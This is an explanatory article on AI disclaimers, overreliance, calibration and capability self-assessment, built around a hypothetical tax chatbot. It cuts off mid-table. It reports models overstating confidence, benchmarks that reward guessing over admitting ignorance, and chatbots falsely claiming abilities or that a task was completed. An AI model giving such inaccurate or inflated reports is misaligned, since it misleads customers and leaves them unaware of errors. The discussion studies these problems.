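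The customer with the deadline also shows why researchers separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is a behaviour, such as filing the figure the system gave. She distrusts the chatbot but still relies on it. A survey that finds lower trust after a warning therefore doesn't establish that people behave differently.

Users can rely on an AI system too little as well as too much. Overreliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have done better by checking it or not using it. Underreliance means rejecting an output that was right. A good warning reduces overreliance without causing much underreliance, so to test one properly, researchers must record what people do with both right and wrong answers.

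### "Results not typical"

The FTC had evidence about vague disclaimers long before chatbots. Sellers of diet products often advertise with customer testimonials. From 1980, the agency's guides let sellers feature unusually good results if they clearly stated either what customers could generally expect or that the results shown had limited relevance to other people. Many chose the second option and printed "results not typical."

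In *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (2003), Hastak and Mazis tested such disclaimers for the FTC. They showed 200 dietary supplement users a letter praising a supplement. Most also received a booklet of 18 testimonials from people who said the supplement had helped their breathing, energy or pain. Four versions of the booklet had a boxed, bold disclaimer on every page. One version's disclaimer read, "You are not likely to have similar results."

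Of the 132 people who saw a disclaimer in a booklet of testimonials for a supplement, one mentioned it when asked what the booklet communicated. When interviewers asked directly about a disclaimer, between 29% and 72% remembered one, depending on the version, and between 27% and 48% could describe it correctly. No version significantly changed what people took from the testimonials. Among people who saw no disclaimer, 71% thought the supplement would reduce breathing problems in at least half of those who tried it, compared with 71% to 76% of people who saw one. The longest disclaimer was noticed most often but worked no better than the others.

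Each group had only about 35 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A disclaimer would have had to change the answers by roughly 20 percentage points to produce a statistically significant result. Most participants were also over 60, the age group that is the product's main market.

Hastak and Mazis's second study, whose results the FTC (2008) published, included a more informative disclosure. People read an advertisement in which customers said they had lost between 48 and 72 pounds. About 33% took it to mean that at least half of new users would lose at least 48 pounds. When the advertisement added that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to match them, the share was 19%. When it stated that the average user loses 10 pounds, the share was close to zero. (These figures leave out the 3% who gave the same answer about an advertisement with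 no weights in it.)

The average probably worked because it gave readers a figure to replace 48 pounds, whereas "Results not typical" leaves them to guess how unusual the results are.

Advertisers objected that people already discount testimonials, and that the FTC could require larger disclaimers instead. A law firm submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ from those in a testimonial. The agency replied that 31% of those asked about weight-loss programmes still expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial, although the survey had not shown them an advertisement. The first study had already tested large boxed disclaimers, and they had failed.

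The FTC withdrew the protection for "results not typical" disclaimers in its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009). Sellers whose testimonials imply typical results without evidence should now state what customers can generally expect. The FTC did not ban other disclaimers, but it doubted that most would work. In *Life in the (Medi)fast lane* (2012), a post about a settlement over a diet programme, it told marketers that "results will vary" notes "aren't likely to disclaim anything."

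A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" resembles "results not typical" in a weight-loss advertisement, while a specific one such as "We get 4 in 10 two-state returns wrong" resembles stating the average weight loss. The comparison is limited because these studies measured what people thought an advertisement claimed, not what they bought or did. Chatbot users also see the notice many times and can learn from the product's errors.

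### Longer warnings about health advice

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings change people's views of chatbots as a source of health information. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The comparison group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot.

The other 384 participants first read a set of risk cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Two groups read about the risks of language models in general, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also received cards on how the models work, which explained, for example, that they generate text from probabilities. Participants had to rate the importance of every card and write a short reflection after each set.

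Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and rated their trust in chatbots for health information on a five-point scale. Average trust was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who had read cards, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Those who had read cards thought less of the chatbots' competence and honesty, and were less willing to follow their advice or share personal details. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. The explanations of how the models work made no clear difference.

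Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but confidence did not rise. It averaged 3.97 in the comparison group and 3.85 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The written reflections suggest a reason. Many participants resolved to verify important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. Some misunderstood the examples, including one who took a card about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

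The effect also varied with the task. After reading the cards, people were less likely to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. For companionship, they preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

People who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about language models began with the most trust and the most confidence. The cards brought them closer to the better-informed people, who became more confident. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten exploratory tests like these, and only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

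The comparison group saw the usual notice, "AI can make mistakes," and no group saw a chatbot without a notice, so the study cannot show whether the usual notice is better than none. The study also did not measure reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The fall in trust could therefore lead people to avoid bad advice, ignore good advice, or both. Confidence is not a substitute for this measure, because people can be confident and still choose badly.

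The card groups also spent much longer thinking about chatbot failures, which may have lowered their trust regardless of what was on the cards. Few companies would make customers do this before letting them ask a question.

### Following right and wrong advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance and included a group that saw no warning. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the logic questions, and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

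One group received the plain advice. For a second group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not have complete information. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth received the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when their own first answer differed.

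| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

With plain advice, people were only slightly more likely to follow the model when it was right than when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a similar pattern in another experiment, in which 359 people followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

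Highlighting and withheld answers significantly reduced overreliance. People in those groups also followed less of the right advice, but that drop was too small to rule out chance. The disclaimer did best, because it led people to follow less of the wrong advice without reducing how much of the right advice they followed. It also added little reading time, whereas withholding the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars.

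Bo and colleagues' study is the best evidence here that a simple disclaimer can help, but that evidence is weak. They compared the ratio of good to bad reliance twelve times, across tasks and ways of counting, and only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04). One such result in twelve could easily be chance. No group's final answers were significantly more accurate than those of the group that received plain advice.

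On the jars, the disclaimer seemed more like a general discouragement from relying on the estimates. The share of people who almost completely adopted a bad estimate fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who almost completely adopted a good one also fell, from 47% to 39%, though this second drop could be due to chance.

The setting differed from ordinary chatbot use in ways that could have shifted the result in either direction. Participants had already chosen an answer, which gave them something to compare with the advice. The researchers had also asked them not to consult other sources, so they could respond to the reminder to verify only by rethinking the problem. That helps with a logic puzzle but would not tell a Tax Expert customer what the tax rule is.

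### Warnings that people read and set aside

Companies could require users to click on a warning so that they notice it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a test of this with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing a paragraph AI had written for them, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own version. Depending on the group, the pop-up either warned of distortions writers tend to dislike, such as making their political opinions seem more extreme, or mentioned ones they tend to accept, such as making their writing clearer.

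None of the pop-ups reliably changed what the writers did. Without a pop-up, they edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. A writer who keeps a clearer paragraph has not necessarily made a mistake, so keeping AI text is weaker evidence of overreliance than a wrong answer to a logic question. But the result suggests that people can read and accept a warning and still use the AI's text because it is convenient.

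*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour among 26 researchers who edited AI-written text about scientific papers. When the interface marked claims that the papers did not support, the researchers trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they did not change its text more. Checking was tiring and their time was limited.

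Other experiments have had mixed results on whether warnings improve decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which a warning reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged people to be sceptical while an AI gave them increasingly poor advice on classifying images. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they did the work, this did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. A biased system errs in a consistent direction, which people may be able to watch for once warned, but general scepticism does not help them decide which advice to reject.

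Even users who check an answer may check it badly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes participants who checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. In real use, people may have little else to check against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from collections of real conversations. Where an answer contained something checkable, it appealed to research, experts or other outside authority 31.9% of the time but included a web address only 1.33% of the time, although the saved copies may lack links that users saw. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. The records do not show how often they checked elsewhere.

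### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites earlier research in which people noticed and obeyed computer security warnings less over time. The line under a chatbot's text box is an extreme case, because it never changes and appears beside every answer, most of which may be fine. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might lose its effect with long use. Their participants saw it at most four times, and Zhou and colleagues' participants went through the cards once, so neither experiment shows what a daily user will do after a year.

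Regular users also seem to find the standard wording unhelpful. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated phrases like "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy." But people may ignore a phrase even if they like it. In Todkar's exploratory study, which relied on self-reports from only 52 participants, some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more.

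### Ignored warnings and general distrust

Customers who ignore a warning are no worse off than they would have been without it, though the company may still cite it in court. If the warning makes them distrust all of the product's output, they lose some of its benefits. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often the product is right and how much harm an error does.

Suppose a notice makes Tax Expert's customers 10 percentage points less likely to use any answer, right or wrong. On 1,000 questions about simple returns, where the chatbot is right 99% of the time, they give up 99 right answers to avoid one wrong one. The notice helps them only if a wrong answer does more than 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true of an answer about a drug dose but is unlikely for most tax questions. On 1,000 two-state questions, where the chatbot is right 60% of the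 time, they give up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, and the notice helps if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

By the same arithmetic, a general notice becomes harder to justify as a model improves, unless people also come to distrust the model less, and a permanent line of text gives them no reason to do so.

Showing the notice only on two-state questions would avoid most of this loss and save customers most of the checking. With 900 simple questions and 100 two-state ones, customers would give up 6 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones, instead of about 95 to avoid about 5. They would also see the notice on only one question in ten, so they would have less chance to get used to it.

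## How a model expresses confidence in its answers

The tax company can put a notice on two-state questions only because it has measured how badly its chatbot does on them. No company can test every question in advance, so customers would be better off if each answer came with an indication of how much to trust it. A model can give this indication as a number ("I'm 80% sure"), in words ("I think") or by declining to answer.

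A model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence its words express. As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. If it gives the letter B a probability of 0.7 on a multiple-choice question, its internal confidence in B is 70%. Customers usually see only the model's words, which may express much more or much less confidence.

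### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose the tax company gives its chatbot 200 hard questions and has it state its confidence in each answer.

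| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 55% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |

The ECE is 7.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 11 percentage points. The formula doesn't distinguish underconfidence, as in the last row, from overconfidence, as in the first. The first row is probably the most dangerous for customers, because they see "95% sure" on answers that are wrong one time in five.

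A low ECE does not guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. Tax Expert answers 951 of 1,000 questions correctly on its usual mix of 900 simple questions and 100 two-state ones. If it attached "95% sure" to every answer, its ECE would be only 0.1 points, which is almost perfect. But a customer with income in two states would also see 95%, even though her chance of getting a right answer is 60%.

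Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot that always states 95% has an AUC of 0.5. If it stated 99% on simple questions and 60% on two-state ones, it would be equally well calibrated, but its AUC would be about 0.88.

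Studies published in 2026 still found that models overstate their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small version of GPT-5.2, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after each answer. Across 38 kinds of task, these ratings were nearly always too optimistic. The models' ratings of how much effort a task had taken better predicted which answers were wrong. Larger models' confidence ratings were about as well calibrated as their effort ratings on standard tasks, but clearly worse on hard ones. The size of the calibration error depends partly on how the researchers converted ratings out of ten into probabilities.

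*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. Most of the models did much worse than the people on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. However, the metacognition score combines calibration on very hard exam questions with two other tests, including a self-assessment questionnaire. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two studies.

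### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such guesses to the way developers train and grade models.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a well-calibrated model will invent such facts after this stage at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Tax law has many facts of this kind, such as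 the filing fee in a small county. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models invented more about concepts that were rarer in their training text.

A model can still have well-calibrated internal confidence at this early stage. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The match worsened after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

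Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no points for "I don't know." The tenth used a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance could score below an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses and gets 6 of them right, so it scores 76 against 70, but it also gives 24 wrong answers. A developer that chooses by score will pick the model that guesses, and a company can truthfully advertise that model's higher accuracy.

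Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This training can therefore reward a model more for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting that it has none.

### When answering should pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

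*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats "I don't know" when the expected score from answering is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
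|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the model that guessed on 30 questions would score 76 − 72 = 4, while the one that answered "I don't know" would still score 70.

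A company could use the same rule to decide when its product should answer. If a wrong refund figure harms a customer three times as much as a right one helps her, the threshold is 75% confidence. Tax Expert should then answer simple questions and send customers with taxes in two states to an accountant. The threshold could be lower for a chatbot that suggests cat names, because a bad suggestion does little harm.

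The rule depends on good calibration. The chatbot in the first table is right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, it would answer those questions and lose an average of one point on each, whereas 95% accuracy would gain it an average of half a point.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not test the argument by training models under different scoring rules. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' findings fit the argument but also suggest that some models decline more readily than others. When the researchers let models decline hard questions, the GPT model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 38.5% to 44.8%. Gemini's rose only from 52.4% to 52.5% because it seldom declined, even though its ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong.

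Connecting a model to a search engine can reduce errors but does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test giving no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

### What users take from the wording

Even good internal confidence helps users only if the model conveys it to them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of it fails to reach them. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' normal explanations were worse at telling them apart, with AUCs of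 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident in answers that began with a phrase such as "I am sure," less confident after "I am somewhat sure," and least confident after "I am not sure." They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be chance. A chatbot that gives three paragraphs of reasons for a refund figure may therefore raise a customer's confidence in the figure without helping her judge whether it is right.

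Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at recognising wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because the researchers had told them to use only what they knew and the model's response.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's," and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's." A model that uses "pretty sure" and "quite sure" interchangeably will therefore affect how much people rely on its answers even when its confidence is the same.

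*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt on people who could look things up. The study gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of them, and a fourth group had no AI. For one of the three groups, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but…"

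| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

Of the two groups that saw the AI express doubt, only the first-person group gave significantly different answers from the group that saw no doubt. This is weak evidence that first-person wording works better, because the number of right answers did not differ significantly between the first-person and impersonal groups. People in the impersonal group also agreed significantly less with answers in which the AI expressed doubt than with its other answers, while the first-person group showed no significant difference.

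The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so answers that expressed doubt were no more likely to be wrong than confident ones. People still did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. People in the first-person group also searched the internet more often when the answer expressed doubt (34% of the time, compared with 23%). But this AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people check more would have helped. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, random doubt would mostly waste people's time.

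Expressions of doubt in the first person made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, and one participant complained that its answers were "very non-committal." A company that judges its chatbot by how often customers return may train it to drop the wording that protects them from errors.

### Disclaimers inside answers

Models add medical disclaimers to their answers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted the answers that included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for models from 2024 and 0.97% for models from 2025.

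The decline seems real, but its size is less certain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also differed greatly between developers, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. They tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they did not measure what people see in the consumer apps.

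For medical images, the study reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models included almost none, but a simple average of all four is still about 10%.

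Even before disclaimers became rare, their presence was a poor indication of how dangerous a wrong answer could be. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone. When given images, models included disclaimers more often in the serious cases.

Sharma and colleagues found that the models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. They consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including one in every answer. From "This dose depends on your kidney function, which you haven't mentioned", a patient would learn why that particular answer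 might be unsafe. If every answer included "I am not a doctor" instead, patients would learn as little about which answers to doubt as they do from the fixed notice under the text box.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their models should express confidence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It states that Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should not create false impressions on purpose, even with technically true statements or selective framing.

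OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version, from May 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to do so more clearly when an error would do more harm. By default, its models should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

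The two companies therefore treat misleading true statements slightly differently. Suppose a customer who files in two states asks Tax Expert how accurate it is, and it replies that about 95% of its answers are right. If the model had the 60% figure for two-state returns and left it out to reassure her, the reply would break both companies' rules. It would break Anthropic's directly, because it is a true statement that creates a false impression, and OpenAI's because the missing figure would change her understanding.

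If nobody had given the model the 60% figure, the same reply would break neither rule, because both concern deliberate deception. The customer would be equally misled, and the company could still be liable, since deception in consumer law does not require intent. A developer's honesty training cannot make up for a deployer withholding its test results from the model.

Publishing a rule does not make models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to check how well its models follow its Model Spec, which the company continues to revise.

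### The objection to hedging

Some people object that a model that expresses doubt about everything is useless, and they are right if it doubts every answer equally. Suppose Tax Expert adds "I may be wrong" to 80% of its answers at random. Of the 1,000 answers, 49 are wrong, so it hedges about 39 of those and 761 right ones. A hedged answer is then wrong 4.9% of the time, the same as an unhedged one, so the hedge doesn't help the customer tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

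Now suppose it hedges 80% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. It hedges about 39 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so 29% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others. In general,

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged / share of right answers hedged).

A hedge is informative only if the model uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Hedging less often does not help if the remaining hedges are just as unrelated to whether the answer is right.

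Developers have reasons to discourage needless hedging as well as false confidence. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, but a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness. A company might prefer vague answers to protect itself, since they can rarely be proved wrong, but its customers would then have to do most of the work they bought the product to do.

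A model can also express doubt by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" when asked for a date, instead of a confident "September 30." They suggest that a model should give the most useful answer that meets the required level of confidence. For a two-state return, Tax Expert might reply that the refund is probably between $400 and $900, and that the exact amount depends on whether the second state gives credit for tax paid in the first. The customer can plan around the range and knows what to ask an accountant.

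## What a model says it can do and has done

A chatbot may make claims about what it can do, promises about what it will do and reports of what it has done. A Tax Expert customer who needs to correct last year's return might read all three in one conversation: "I can amend that for you," "I'll submit it tonight" and "I've submitted it." The claim is false if the model can fill in the form but can't submit it. The promise is false if the model runs only when the customer sends a message, and the report is false if the model didn't submit the form.

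A chatbot's false report that it has completed a task usually does the most harm, because the customer stops acting. If she doubts that the chatbot can amend her tax return, she can ask it to try, and if it promises to submit the return tonight, she may check tomorrow. But if she believes it has already submitted the return, she has no reason to do anything until the tax authority writes to her.

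### Why a model may lack the facts

A model can make all three false statements without anyone intending to mislead the customer. It learns what AI systems can do largely from text written before its training ended, and that text describes older systems. It also learns from a great deal of writing by people, who have computers, colleagues and time to work after a conversation ends. "I'll have this ready by Monday" is a normal reply from a person who has agreed to do some work. A model trained to produce likely replies may write the same sentence, even though it won't work on the task before Monday.

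A model's tools differ from product to product, so it can't learn from training which ones it currently has. It depends on the deployer's instructions for that. If those instructions don't mention filing, a model that says "Yes, I can file that" is guessing.

A model also learns the result of an action only from the text a tool sends back. Suppose Tax Expert submits a return and the tax authority's system replies "received," but the authority rejects the form overnight because of a wrong identity number. The model could truthfully say "I've submitted your return," but nothing in the conversation would show it that "Your return is filed and you're done" was false.

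Models also make mistakes about facts about themselves that are the same in every product. Li and colleagues asked 18 models to choose which way they could persuade someone, by answering messages thoughtfully or by relying on charm and beauty. On questions like this, the models scored an average of 62% above random guessing. If every question had two options, they got about 81% right, which is low for such simple questions.

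### Predicting success before starting

To say "I can do this" truthfully, a model must also judge, before or during a task, whether it can do it, which is called capability self-assessment. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in three programming experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

In one experiment, researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely each model was to solve each task in one attempt. The instructions warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake." The models then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they solved than for those they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

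In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 of these sequences. Because a failure costs as much as a success earns, a model should accept only when its chance of success is above 50%. A model that accepts every contract, or declines every one, earns nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

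The models could see their earlier results and had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but all of them still predicted success on more than half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often, and by the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers. Its profits rose even though it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

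In an invented example, a model that accepts 99% of the jobs it can do and 94% of those it can't earns ½ × (0.99 − 0.94), or 2.5 cents per contract. If it is more selective and accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents, even though it is no better at telling the jobs apart. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high.

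In the third experiment, which used longer tasks, ten models or settings from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For most models, these estimates did not improve as they learned more about the problems, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve, but also gained it slowly on problems they failed. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

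SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests weaken this third result, because a model that grew confident in good work could look overconfident if the tests rejected that work. The faulty tests don't explain the results of the first two experiments, which used other tasks. Barkan and colleagues did not test people on the same work, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people did, or better. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

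The growing confidence matters most to customers in long jobs. If Tax Expert spends twenty minutes on a return with income from two states, its progress messages may sound more and more certain even when the return will end up wrong.

### Solving a problem or passing it on

A model that predicts it may fail at a task can delegate it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied whether training can teach small models to choose, before attempting an answer, between solving a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger system.

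Instructions alone did not get models to choose reliably which problems to attempt. Two models that had not been trained to make this choice decided to attempt all 722 programming problems they were given, though their code was right only 56% and 68% of the time.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers had it attempt every training question five times. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, if at least three were. They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the correct choice for each question. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning and made its own choice, receiving +1 if the choice was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

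Models trained to copy the bare choices kept, on average, only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Adding written reasons to the examples raised these figures to between 83% and 91%, while the models trained by reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. Yang and colleagues retested every model's ability after training because training can make a model's "I can't do this" true by making the model worse.

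Reinforcement learning also led to better choices in most of the comparisons. After this training, one model with four billion parameters chose correctly whether to attempt a mathematics question 87.8% of the time. The same model chose correctly only 79.0% of the time after learning from a stronger model's written reasons. This second version chose to solve 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but it often picked the wrong ones. Attempting every question would have been the correct choice 81.8% of the time.

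Yang and colleagues then let two trained models pass mathematics questions to a much larger one. The table shows how many answers the whole system got right.

| Who answers | With the 1.7-billion-parameter model | With the 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The small model answers everything | 60% | 69% |
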